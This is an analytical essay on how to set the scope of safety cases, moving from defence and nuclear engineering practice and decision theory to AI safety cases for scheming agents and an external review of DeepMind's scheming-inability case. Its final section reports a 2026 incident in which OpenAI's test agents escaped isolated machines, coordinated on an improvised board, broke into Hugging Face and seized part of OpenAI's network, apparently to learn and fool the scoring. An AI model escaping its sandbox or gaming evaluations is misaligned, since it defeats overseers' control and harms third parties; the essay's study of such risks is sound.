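Safety engineers would have set the length of the postponement before the argument began. When the British Ministry of Defence orders equipment, it agrees with the contractor what each safety report will contain and when it is due. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the ministry's online safety manual, lists ten occasions for a report in a typical large project, including the start of trials, the commitment to production and the equipment's entry into service.

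Regulators moved toward this approach after serious accidents. Kelly's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003) mentions the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster and the Clapham rail crash in London. In his account, the designers and operators had failed to show that they had considered safety thoroughly, though they had not simply ignored it. Companies had previously claimed safety by following the regulator's rules, for instance on construction. Under the newer approach, they had to make the argument for safety themselves.

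### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case divides a large claim into smaller ones until each can be supported with evidence. In one of Kelly's examples, the large claim is that the control system of an industrial press contains no faults in its logic. The argument is that the system meets every safety requirement and is free of every identified software hazard. One of the smaller claims is that the press can close unintentionally after its point of no return only if a component fails. The evidence for that claim is a set of tests aimed at the hazard and a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Adelard, a safety consultancy, also builds its cases from claims, arguments and evidence.

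A safety case's argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and Kelly found that writers often neglect it. They hand over hundreds of pages of fault trees and leave the reader to guess what the pages are meant to show. He notes that a company can have a document called the Safety Case without having a safety case. Churchman had complained that most operations researchers' studies misled managers in a similar way.

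"Context-free safety is impossible to argue," Kelly writes, and he suggests trying it with a house-brick. A brick is safe in a garden wall and dangerous on the edge of a scaffold above a sidewalk, and no test on the brick alone can distinguish the two. This is why the standard British definition, which ASEMS's *Safety Case* reproduces, requires a case that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". The Ministry of Defence (MOD) also includes the boundary in its definition of a system, which is a combination of elements "with defined boundaries" that people use together in a defined environment for some purpose. Churchman also thought that purpose determines what belongs to a system, but he would have asked who chose the application and who defined the boundaries.

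Kelly wants writers to answer part of this in a section on scope that says what they include and exclude (sabotage is his example), how long the system and the argument are supposed to last, which version they are discussing, and where it meets the systems around it. A safety case for a new car braking system would have to define "normal operation", because an argument about ordinary driving may not hold for a car towing a trailer down a mountain.

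### Four reasons to close the scope

Closing the scope makes it possible to refute a safety claim. If a developer says only that its model is safe, no accident can prove it wrong, because the developer can always reply that somebody misused the model or connected it to the wrong thing. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, ran into a version of this problem when they wrote a trial safety case for RobotCorp, an invented company whose robots work alongside people. They had borrowed Google DeepMind's assumption that a company's oversight would work as well on an AI system as on its human employees. Nobody had quantified the assumption and no measurement bore on it, so they withdrew it, reasoning that an argument that cannot fail does not help a case.

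They replaced it with a claim that RobotCorp's checks would catch at least a given share of harmful code planted by testers. They described an opponent who writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer, knows the whole review process, and can spread an attack over many small changes, but cannot alter the checking tools. The claim is unfinished because they have not set the share, but a tester would know how to attack it. Nobody can design the severe test Churchman wanted for a claim until somebody has said what the claim covers.

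Evidence also has to match the claim. Suppose a company wants to show that a machine fails less than once in 10,000 uses. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of 30,000 uses without a failure would be about 5 percent. So 30,000 clean trials are fairly strong support for the claim, provided the company ran them under the conditions the claim covers. If it ran them in a dry laboratory and the machine will be used on a ship, the company needs new trials or a good argument that salt water makes no difference. If the claim covers all conditions, no set of trials can match it.

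This mismatch was one reason RobotCorp couldn't simply rely on DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5, the model it wanted to use. DeepMind's claim covered use inside Google, where it could assume certain oversight was in place. As Barrett and colleagues put it, a customer "acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". They also took DeepMind's "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit of $10 million.

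Someone also has to sign the safety case. In the ministry's terms, a person who "agrees" a report confirms that, as far as they know, it fairly represents the situation, while a person who "authorises" it accepts responsibility. They remain responsible even if they followed a regulator's advice. Nobody can sensibly accept responsibility for everything a machine might do anywhere, so a signature on a case with unlimited scope would mean very little.

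A narrow scope can protect the signer more than the public. Churchman despised analysts who disclosed just enough to protect themselves legally, and an official could use a list of exclusions in the same way. Barrett and colleagues offer a partial remedy. The person making the decision has to write down what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it. They then take tests, such as finding an error that an expert has planted in the case or predicting which claims would weaken if the model changed halfway through. The team has not yet tried these tests on anyone.

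Finally, decisions have deadlines, and people still inquiring when one passes have in effect chosen to leave things as they are. Kelly describes how Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, needed safety cases before each of three steps: first loading fuel, first generating power, and supplying the national grid. The reactor stayed off while the operators waited for approval, so delay cost them money but created no new danger from the reactor. If an AI developer's staff already use a model while others study its safety, delay leaves everyone exposed to any danger the study might have found.

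ASEMS advises projects to consult competent people and stop analyzing when the case is robust enough, which leaves most of the difficulty to those people's judgment. A project can go ahead with gaps in its information if it restricts how people use the equipment, but it should first ask how to enforce the restrictions and whether they might interact dangerously. A project may also conclude that the system isn't safe enough, so a deadline doesn't oblige anyone to approve it.

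The decision-maker should know what would be lost by waiting. In the RobotCorp trial, one team member wrote that the decision depended on this loss and that they did not understand it at all. Churchman would not have been surprised, since the loss is an opportunity cost.

### RobotCorp draws its boundary

Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, self-driving cars and philosophy spent 12 weeks on the trial, with support from two others. They played RobotCorp's safety experts and the person responsible for the decision. In the story, the company's chief executive wants engineers to use an agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software faster and more cheaply. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with some independence. The team focused on scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues an aim that conflicts with the company's intentions.

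Their main claim is that the probability of the agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months is less than one in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The claim covers the agent as RobotCorp has set it up, including the software around the model and the agent's permissions. A new version may not add code to the product until it passes new tests.

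| Position | What belongs there |
|---|---|
| Inside the boundary | The agent as RobotCorp configures it; checks on the code it writes; safeguards in the robots; monitoring for attacks on other company systems |
| Relied on but not assured | Gemini 2.5 as Google supplies it; the internet; RobotCorp's corporate departments; laws and regulation; the decision-maker |
| Left to separate cases or out of scope | Misuse by people; mistakes by the agent; full assurance of the company's computer security |

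The middle row contains what the argument depends on but isn't meant to prove. RobotCorp can test how the agent behaves in its own offices, but it can't vouch for a model that another company trained. The decision-maker is also in that row. Churchman said that systems analysts often leave themselves out of the system they study, and the team partly makes up for this by testing the decision-maker's understanding separately.

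Misuse and mistakes are in the bottom row, but they still count toward the main claim, which limits the risk to one in 10,000, or 100 in a million. The team allows 50 in a million for misuse, 25 for mistakes and 25 for scheming, and develops only the scheming argument. If the separate case on misuse could show only that the risk was below 100 in a million, the total would be 150, or about one in 6,700, and the main claim would fail however good the work on scheming was. The draft also allows the whole 25 for scheming to go to harm through the robots' code, which leaves nothing for harm the agent might do by acting directly on the company's own systems. The team says it has not yet settled how to divide the risk, and that nobody has derived the one in 10,000 figure.

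Nobody could check that number by observation either, because by the earlier arithmetic that would take 30,000 harmless three-month periods, or 7,500 years. The team therefore has to base its argument on parts it can test, such as how much planted code the checks catch and whether the robots' physical limits hold when the software is wrong.

The team first considered using Gemini for general purposes throughout the company, but found objections they could not answer. They then narrowed the use to the group that writes product code. At the same time, so that they could close the scope, they swept more into the system: the whole software development process, the way the company learns from problems, and the robots' surroundings. The wider system gave them more places to catch a mistake. Even a scheming agent would have trouble hurting anyone through a robot with a hard force limit that no software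 can override.

They also changed the decision. At the end of the trial, the company chooses whether to pay for more controls and evidence, and it decides later whether to use the agent. It can reverse the first choice fairly easily, so the case for that choice can be weaker. This is a reasonable way to act on partial knowledge, though one team member worried that it might lead to an endless series of similar decisions.

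The team's limits still have problems. Harm counts over the whole life of the robots, but the main claim concerns only the next three months, and a robot that ships in the second month could injure someone in its fifth year. Comparing its case with British guidance on employees who betray their employers, the team noticed that the agent might influence a member of staff or help a malicious outsider. Its rule assigns a harm with several causes to the branch that matches the main cause, but the team has not tested the rule on such harms. The team also admits that in real engineering, leaving misuse to another safety case might mean that somebody had chosen the wrong dangers to study.

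Churchman would have started with RobotCorp's goal, which is for its engineers to get more done. The authors mention that the company could train them, hire cheaper programmers abroad or buy other tools instead of using the agent, but they do not compare the agent's likely benefits with the cost of controlling it. Even a flawless safety case would therefore leave open whether the agent was a good use of the money.

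### When nobody can list the uses

RobotCorp's task was manageable because it had one use in mind. The developer of a general-purpose model has to make a safety case for a product that people will use to write poems, draft contracts and operate computers. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that safety cases in aviation and nuclear power rely on clear boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, and that the newest AI systems have none of these.

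Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, explain why a model's uses are hard to list. Developers have to consider intended uses, unintended uses and reasonably foreseeable misuses. What a model can do depends on the instructions people give it and the tools they connect to it, so a list that was complete at release may be out of date after someone connects the model to a bank account. Ziosi and colleagues found that most organizations do not list misuses systematically.

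The maker of a brick can't list all its uses either, but people accept this because they know roughly what a brick can do and, unlike software, it doesn't gain new abilities through updates.

The usual measures of acceptable risk also assume a known use. As Ziosi and colleagues report, American aviation requires that the kinds of failure that would prevent safe flight and landing occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours, and British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. An hour of flight is much the same on any airliner, but an hour with a general-purpose model might be a homework session or an attempt to break into a hospital's records, so a regulator can learn little about either from an average over all such hours. Developers mostly set capability thresholds instead, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Ziosi and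 colleagues object that these thresholds often neglect circumstances that affect the likelihood of harm.

Scope is also hard to set when different organizations own different parts of a system. Suppose a hospital buys an appointment assistant from a small firm, which built it on a large developer's model and connected it to another company's email service. The developer tested the model without the email service, the firm tested the assistant on invented patients, and the hospital assumed that both had done enough. If the assistant sends a patient's records to the wrong address, each can say that its scope left the problem to someone else. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that there is no standard way to list such dependencies or divide responsibility for them when setting the scope, which creates blind spots where the parts join. They class this as a challenge to traditional risk management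 itself, whereas they treat the failure to consider misuses as a shortcoming in how organizations apply it. Even experts can have trouble telling what a system includes. The outside reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools and memory.

A developer wouldn't need to list uses if it could show that its model can't cause serious harm anywhere. Barrett and colleagues expect such arguments to stop working for the most capable models, and cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A developer might instead argue that its model can be trusted in every setting because its aims are good, but Barrett and colleagues know of no such case. They recommend that AI developers, like suppliers of railway and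 car components, state the conditions under which their safety claim holds and what the buyer must do to keep it true. Stating these conditions would have helped RobotCorp considerably, but it would help much less with a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't make anonymous users meet them.

Writers can also close a scope by leaving out something they know to be important. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by an international group of experts, covers the risks of the most capable AI systems and how well 24 countries are prepared for them. It describes military uses as dangerous in many ways and an important part of the subject, but does not examine them, "in keeping with" its research focus. Although the report surveys risks and does not claim that any system is safe, Ulrich's standard for an honest boundary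 still applies. Disclosing the exclusion lets readers object to it, but the reason given does little more than restate the exclusion. The executive summary then ranks crime, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns, without repeating that military uses were excluded. A minister who read only the summary could easily take this as a ranking of all the dangers.

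### What stays open

Engineers close the scope of a safety case report but keep the case behind it open. The ministry uses "safety case" for the whole body of argument and evidence, which nobody can approve. Officials approve a safety case report, which summarizes the case at a particular time. They can clear a ship for trials while engineers continue to work on the case, just as Churchman's grocer could go on selling sugar while the Bureau of Standards improved its scales.

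The ministry also agrees with Churchman that people should keep challenging their arguments. It says they should do so throughout the equipment's life, "in an attempt to refute them". If new evidence undermines an argument they had accepted, they should question the whole case, and they may have to take the equipment out of service. Feakins and colleagues warn against "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what people had already decided. Singer had a similar reason for telling inquirers to look harder when all their readings agreed.

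The inquiry should also start early. Kelly describes a new plant at Sellafield, a British nuclear site, whose designers worked more or less independently of the people writing its safety case. The safety department found serious hazards in the finished proposal. The designers produced another at great expense, and the department found different hazards in it. Only the third redesign, which built the safety case into the design requirements, was acceptable.

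The agreement is only partial, because the ministry wants people to revisit the case when the equipment changes, for example in its condition, role or surroundings, or when an accident reveals something new. A naval engineer who followed this advice for thirty years would keep asking whether the ship was safe for its purpose, but Churchman would also have wanted someone to ask whether the navy needed the ship.

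Even with their narrower task, many engineers have difficulty keeping a safety case up to date, Kelly and McDermid report in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*. Whenever a regulation, a test result or part of the design changes, the engineers have to work out which claims in the original argument the change affects. If the writers never spelled out that argument, the engineers have to reconstruct it from the fault trees.

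## Can one calculate when to stop inquiring?

An engineer who has worked out which claims a design change affects still has to decide how many tests to rerun. If she could calculate the number, she would have a reason to stop that didn't depend on the budget or schedule. This is the first point on which Churchman disagrees with people who think an inquiry can be complete, although his early work supplies half of the calculation.

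### How sure is sure enough

In *Theory of Experimental Inference* (1948), Churchman argued that scientists make an ethical judgment when they decide which hypotheses to accept. The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the argument its best-known form in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), and credited earlier versions to Churchman, Ackoff and the statistician Abraham Wald. The argument conflicts with the usual ideal of objectivity, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, that value judgments should not influence what scientists claim.

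Rudner based his argument on the moment when a scientist accepts a result, rather than on the familiar point that scientists choose problems they care about, because a critic can reply that those choices come before the science starts. No evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so whoever accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had made themselves that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had put the question to them in that form.

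A little algebra turns this into a rule. Let *p* be the chance that a product is dangerous, *A* the loss from wrongly accepting it as safe, and *R* the loss from wrongly rejecting it. Accepting it brings an expected loss of *p* × *A*, and rejecting it brings an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *R*. Accepting is better when *pA* is less than (1 − *p*)*R*, which is the same as

*p* < *R* / (*A* + *R*).

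If wrongly accepting a drug is 99 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, then *A* = 99, *R* = 1, and the threshold is 1 percent. If shipping a bad batch of buckles is only three times as bad as scrapping a good one, the threshold is 25 percent.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out how large a loss a risk limit implies. The RobotCorp team wanted the chance of unacceptable harm over three months to be below one in 10,000. Suppose the company would gain $1 million from its AI agent in that time. If it refused the agent at any higher risk, it would be treating the harm as a loss of about $10 billion. That is a thousand times the team's $10 million limit, although the team also counted any death as unacceptable. Perhaps a company should be that careful with other people's lives, but its managers could argue about $10 billion more easily than about one in 10,000.

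### Reporting a number instead

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey agreed that accepting hypotheses would require value judgments and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. In his view, they should report how probable each one is and leave the decision to the people who have to act.

His example was a batch of polio vaccine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has a 0.1 percent chance of containing live virus. A veterinarian who would inject pet monkeys at any risk below 1 percent should use it, but a physician who would inject children only at a risk below 0.001 percent should not. Whether a scientist accepts or rejects the batch as safe, the verdict will be wrong for one of them. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would be wrong for anyone who could reasonably use a looser one.

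Jeffrey thought the difficulty was worse for scientific laws, since people rely on the same law in many decisions, and the consequences of a mistake vary widely among them. The same is true of a general-purpose AI model, so nobody can assign a number to *A* until somebody limits the scope. A safety case for one stated use is more like a batch of vaccine labeled for children, so Jeffrey's objection gives engineers another reason to limit the scope.

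Rudner had anticipated the objection. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.1 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.1 percent, and so has judged the evidence for that figure strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept that hypothesis either. But he counted Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his view and conceded that these difficulties might be fatal. He also admitted that his account looked nothing like ordinary science, since textbooks print Maxwell's equations as laws, without a probability.

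The philosopher Isaac Levi took another way out by distinguishing accepting a hypothesis as true from acting on it for some practical purpose, as Franco (2024) recounts in *A Historical Perspective on Values*. This distinction may protect a physicist, but it does little for the writer of a safety case, who writes so that somebody can act. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by appealing to the difference between private and public decisions.

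Reporting probabilities also fails to keep values out for a simpler reason. Jeffrey's advice doesn't help a tester choose how many trials to run, and the sensible number depends on how serious a mistake would be. One tester might run 100 trials and another 10,000, and both could report honest probabilities. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which deals with tests in which people try to provoke an AI model into harmful behavior, gives a formula for whether a result supports a claim of safety, based on the harm rate, the number of trials and the standard of evidence. A laboratory can use it before testing to find out what it may claim.

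The laboratory still has to choose how much risk of error to accept. A run of 30,000 trials without a failure supports a failure rate below one in 10,000, but a true rate of one in 10,000 would still produce such a run 5 percent of the time. Reducing that to 1 percent takes about 46,000 trials. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook saying that there is "nothing sacred" about such levels.

Singer had suggested stating findings in a form that includes both the number and the decision. Instead of "X is P", an inquirer would say that the object "is to be taken as having property P plus or minus E". The margin E expresses the uncertainty, as Jeffrey wanted. Churchman read "is to be taken" as an instruction that a community of inquirers gives itself. He also read it as an ethical judgment, because the community is partly judging whether the resulting actions will be right. The physician and the veterinarian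 would also need to state what the vaccine is to be taken as safe *for*.

### What another look is worth

The threshold is for people who have finished collecting evidence, but anyone still collecting it needs to know whether more would be worth collecting. Simon's house seller avoided having to calculate this by taking the first offer that met her price.

In his 1962 paper on inquiry, Churchman imagined an experimenter who decides at the end of each phase whether to gather more data, change the test and then gather more, or stop. He called this the "elusive" experiment and compared it to a doctor who keeps revising what to look for while examining a patient. He admitted that it would also suit someone who wanted to prove what he already believed. His safeguard was to fix the rules for choosing in advance, which requires a value for each outcome and an estimate of how each choice leads to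 it. After thalidomide and other failures, drug regulators adopted a similar safeguard and began requiring companies to register a trial's plan before running it.

In an invented case, with all amounts in thousands of dollars, a company has a machine ready for release. There is a 2 percent chance that the machine contains a serious hazard, which would cost 1,000. A round of testing costs 10 and has a 60 percent chance of finding a hazard if one exists, and the engineers can fix whatever they find for free. Holding back a safe machine would cost the company 100, so its threshold for holding the machine back is a hazard probability of 100/1,100, or about 9 percent. Because 2 percent is below that threshold, the company will release the machine whether or not it tests, and it only has to decide how long to test.

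The first round is worth 0.02 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 12, which is more than the 10 it costs, so the company should look. If it finds nothing, the chance of a hazard falls to 0.81 percent, because out of every 1,000 machines like this one, 20 would have the hazard and the test would catch 12, leaving 8 among the 988 that passed. A second round is then worth 0.0081 × 0.6 × 1,000, or about 4.9, so the company should stop. In general, another round is worth running as long as the chance of a hazard, times the chance of finding it, times the loss, exceeds the cost of the round.

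The 1,000 was the company's own loss. Suppose the hazard would also do 2,000 worth of harm to people living near the machine, bringing the total to 3,000.

| Round | Chance of a hazard beforehand | Worth, counting only the company | Worth, counting the neighbors too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 12 | 36 |
| 2 | 0.81% | 4.9 | 14.6 |
| 3 | 0.33% | 2.0 | 5.9 |

Each round still costs 10, so the company should now do two rounds. It would pay the whole cost of the second round and get 4.9 of the benefit, while the neighbors would get 9.7. Both calculations are correct, but they count different people, and the company cannot learn from either one whether it ought to count the neighbors.

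AI agents now face this kind of choice when they can check for danger before they act. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) reports that in four of the most capable models, the severity of the possible harm and the burden of looking had more influence on whether they looked than the probability of harm did. In the calculation above, probability matters as much as severity, since halving either one halves the value of a round. An agent that gives probability too little weight will tend to check too often for unlikely disasters and too seldom for likely, moderate harms. The models that looked most often were not necessarily the ones that stopped most often once they knew of a danger, so testing only whether a model stops won't show a developer whether it looks.

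### Where the numbers come from

The calculation treats the rounds as independent, so a second round has a 60 percent chance of catching a hazard the first one missed. Suppose instead that there are ten equally likely kinds of hazard, and the test always catches six of them and never catches the other four. The first round is still worth 12, and a clean result still leaves a 0.81 percent chance of a hazard. But repeating the test is now worth nothing, however large the loss. The company would need a different test, for the same reason that measuring again can't show Singer's inquirer that his ruler and the object are expanding together.

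The company might estimate the 60 percent by planting hazards and counting how many the testers catch. This would assume that planted hazards resemble real ones, and testing that would require further assumptions. Churchman had seen this problem in 1948. Giere (1972) reports in *Comments* that the early chapters of Churchman's book examined the new statistical methods of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson as a possible basis for all reasoning from evidence. Churchman concluded that every such inference rests on factual assumptions, and that inquirers can't test all of these by the same methods without making more.

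The 2 percent is harder to justify than the 60 percent. Jeffrey noted that the most influential statisticians of his day thought that in many cases nobody has reasonable grounds for such a figure. For these cases, Wald proposed choosing the plan with the smallest worst-case expected loss. If the company plans three rounds, its expected loss is 30 without a hazard and about 80 with one. The losses are 40 and 42 for four rounds, and 50 and 27 for five. Under Wald's rule the company would therefore plan four rounds, although someone who believed the 2 percent would stop after one.

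Jeffrey objected that this treats nature as an opponent who knows what we fear. He allowed that there are times for the greatest caution, but said nobody had explained when they are. Scheming AI may be such a case. The agent that the RobotCorp team planned for knew the whole review process, so, like Wald's imaginary opponent, it could choose whatever the checks were worst at catching.

### Calculating the boundary

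To calculate whether to take the neighbors into account, the company could treat the question as one more round of inquiry and weigh the price of a neighborhood survey against the chance that it would change the testing plan. But to estimate that chance, the company has to know roughly what the neighbors stand to lose, which is what the survey was meant to find out. Churchman's bank modeler faced a similar circular problem.

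Churchman's 1962 paper explains why the company might never notice the problem. He asked whether people can recognize that one part of a system is failing without studying the rest. Factory inspectors assume they can when they chart a machine's output and step in if it drifts outside set limits. He thought Simon's good-enough decision maker relied on the same assumption. The company's own figures would justify stopping after one round, and no test of the machine would lead it to the neighbors. Churchman proposed judging each part by examining the whole system as well as the part itself.

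He made the point more sharply in a talk in Tokyo in 1963. In *Knowledge and Action*, Churchman (1964) wrote that analysts who understand only a piece of a manager's world have no justification for saying that he should attend to that piece. Managers have little time, and a study takes up their attention as well as the money spent on analysts' fees. The 10 in the example does not include whatever else the managers would have noticed that week.

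Churchman had some evidence that correct calculations often go unused. In experiments at Berkeley, he and a colleague, Philburn Ratoosh, had groups of five people run a small imaginary firm. In some groups, one member had worked out the right policy beforehand and had to persuade the others, who almost always rejected it. Some of his graduate students also wrote to people who had published cases in the journal *Operations Research* during its first six years, asking whether managers had carried out their recommendations. The students did not find sufficient evidence in any case that the managers had. The advice rejected in the experiments was correct, so these results don't count against the arithmetic, but they suggest that a stopping rule won't settle much in an organization whose managers are busy with something else.

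### Rough estimates

People who use such calculations rarely claim that the numbers are exact. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) includes a model of how far an AI system might help people who want to do harm. The paper describes it as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but considers an uncertain model generally more helpful than none. It advises caution when a safety case depends heavily on the model's details. Making every estimate pessimistic would be one way to allow for the uncertainty, but the paper raises the concern that overly conservative evaluations would be "crying wolf" and would burden companies unnecessarily.

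This is a good defense of estimates inside the boundary, because small errors there waste little money. If the real chance of a hazard had been 1.5 percent instead of 2, the first round would have been worth 9, and the company would have wasted 1 by spending 10 on it.

Rough figures can even help with the boundary, as the town's margin did in the choice between a school and a clinic. After one clean round, a second is worth its cost only if the total loss from the hazard is more than about 2,060. The company has counted 1,000, so it needs to ask only whether everything it left out could come to more than 1,060. The answer is probably no for a pump in a remote field, and clearly yes, without a survey, for a chlorine tank beside a school. Asking this takes a few minutes and is a first step toward sweeping in the neighbors.

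Someone has to think of the neighbors before calculating, though, and a parent who says that no saving could justify a risk to the school hasn't given a figure to compare with 1,060. Better estimates won't settle whether such a refusal should prevail, or whether the neighbors ought to count at all, because those are moral questions.

The rest of the disagreement is about how often something outside the boundary would have changed the decision, a factual question that people could answer. Before closing the scope, developers would write down which losses they had counted and how large an omitted loss would have to be to change their decision. Some years later, independent investigators would separate the harms that developers had listed but misjudged from those that nobody had listed or that fell on people nobody had counted. If nearly all the serious harms were on the lists, rough estimates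 would be good enough and developers should work on improving them. If most came from outside the lists, better arithmetic would have prevented few of them. The investigators would also have to look at narrow safety cases after which nothing went wrong, because studying only accidents would make every boundary look too narrow.

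## What closed scopes have left out

Churchman would expect widening a closed scope to change the verdict quite often, while an engineer with a deadline would expect a longer report with the same verdict. Two events in 2026 bear on this disagreement: an outside review of a safety case that Google DeepMind had published, and a break-in by AI agents that OpenAI was testing.

### Six reviewers and one safety case

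The safety case concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the family of models that the fictional company RobotCorp wanted to use. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can and have "situational awareness", an understanding of what it is and the setting it is working in. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on tests of both abilities, so DeepMind concluded that it could not cause severe harm by scheming.

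In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, six people with backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning describe how they tested this argument. Each worked on it about one day a week for three months, roughly four months of one person's time in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. They set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy, to counter authors' tendency to confirm what they already believe.

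DeepMind's main claim was that "AI model X in deployment Y" could not cause severe harm even if its aims were wrong, but the reviewers had trouble telling what X and Y referred to. X might or might not include the model's tools and memory. This matters because the reviewers counted eleven components in the whole system and, by their account, DeepMind's tests covered one. Y was "internal deployment", which might mean a team at Google DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Gmail.

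The case also left unclear which causes of harm it covered. DeepMind's text was mostly about scheming, but its main claim was not limited to scheming. The reviewers could not tell whether the case covered harm from a person misusing a model that was also scheming, or from an ordinary mistake by the model. DeepMind's safety framework treats misuse and misalignment as separate categories, so a harm that combines them can be left out of both.

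The case had no firm expiry date either. DeepMind expected it to hold for the near future, including for immediate successors within four months, but did not specify any measurable change that would end it sooner. The reviewers found this worrying because situational awareness and planning make a model more useful. The developer would therefore spend those four months trying to strengthen some of the abilities that the argument assumed the model lacked.

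Widening the scope changed the reviewers' verdict on the evidence. They thought the tests gave moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on tasks like these, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in real use. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness depended on the model noticing that it had to change a configuration file. Nine failures on such similar tests are like Singer's repeated readings with one ruler, which agree but add little evidence.

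The reviewers found that DeepMind had not justified its claim, but they did not conclude that the model was dangerous. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had published it as research, and they judged it by the standards for a release. If DeepMind only meant to sketch such an argument, many of the gaps are normal. The reviewers blamed the state of the field more than the company.

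Their experience also suggests that widening a scope need not take long. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts. Together, these notes already contained many of the problems that the team later spent weeks developing. The reviewers say that if they had been in close contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. A few hours spent asking what X and Y stood for would probably have achieved much of the benefit.

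### Harm without stealth

DeepMind assumed in its argument that ordinary oversight stops employees from causing severe harm unless they are extremely good at hiding what they do. The reviewers offered two counterexamples. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, losing the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, a faulty change got past the usual checks and into a system where it could do enormous damage, without anyone needing to hide anything.

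CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital. The reviewers had defined severe harm as a single incident causing a loss above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital lost less than $500 million. Both disasters were accidents, so DeepMind could reply that its argument was about deliberate sabotage. But a model that meant harm could make the same kind of change as a careless engineer, and it would need to look innocent only until the change was released. This weakens the premise that such a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans.

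The examples do not show how often a harmful change would get through, since the reviewers did not count the updates that went out safely. They do suggest looking at Google's own procedures, which the safety case did not cover. The company would have to study these to find out which systems let one approved change reach millions of computers, because better tests of stealth would not show that.

### Who decides what is severe

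The reviewers supplied their own definition of severe harm because the safety case contained none. In a separate 2025 paper, DeepMind researchers described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" but did not set a threshold. They wrote that whether a given harm is severe "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide" but one for society. They classified only the extremes, counting human extinction as severe and excluding a self-driving car crash because human drivers already have fatal crashes regularly.

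Ulrich, who denied experts any special authority over values, would have agreed with part of this. But leaving society to define severe harm left a gap in the safety case, because society had not set a threshold. If the model caused an accident that cost $800 million, DeepMind could say that the harm wasn't severe and the case had held, while a critic could say the opposite. The reviewers answered that, until society agrees on a threshold, the developer has to state what scale of harm its case covers.

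Public bodies have proposed different thresholds. The reviewers cite a New York law that counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or severely injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property, and a British security agency that defines severe loss of life as 101 to 1,000 deaths. An incident that killed 70 people would exceed the New York threshold but fall below the British range, while RobotCorp's limit was a single death.

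The self-driving example contains a moral decision, although the researchers offered it as an easy case. They defined severe harm to exclude any harm that happens regularly. If AI agents emptied the savings of 20 families every week, the harm would still not count as severe after ten years and 10,400 families. Many people would think the regularity made it worse.

A developer can choose a threshold without claiming the right to settle the matter. It can publish the number, say who chose it, and invite objections before anyone relies on the case. Someone who wants a lower number could then argue for it, but this would not help those of Churchman's enemies who reject any number.

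### A break-in during testing

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It runs such tests to find out what a model can do and which safeguards it will need after release. The agents worked on isolated virtual computers, and OpenAI did not intend them to reach the internet or, in most cases, one another. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the agents got around these restrictions, broke into Hugging Face and took control of part of OpenAI's own research network. A model built only for internal research did most of this.

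Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI's scoring worked, so that they could fool it. They believed the scoring would check how they had found their answers, but OpenAI had not built that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

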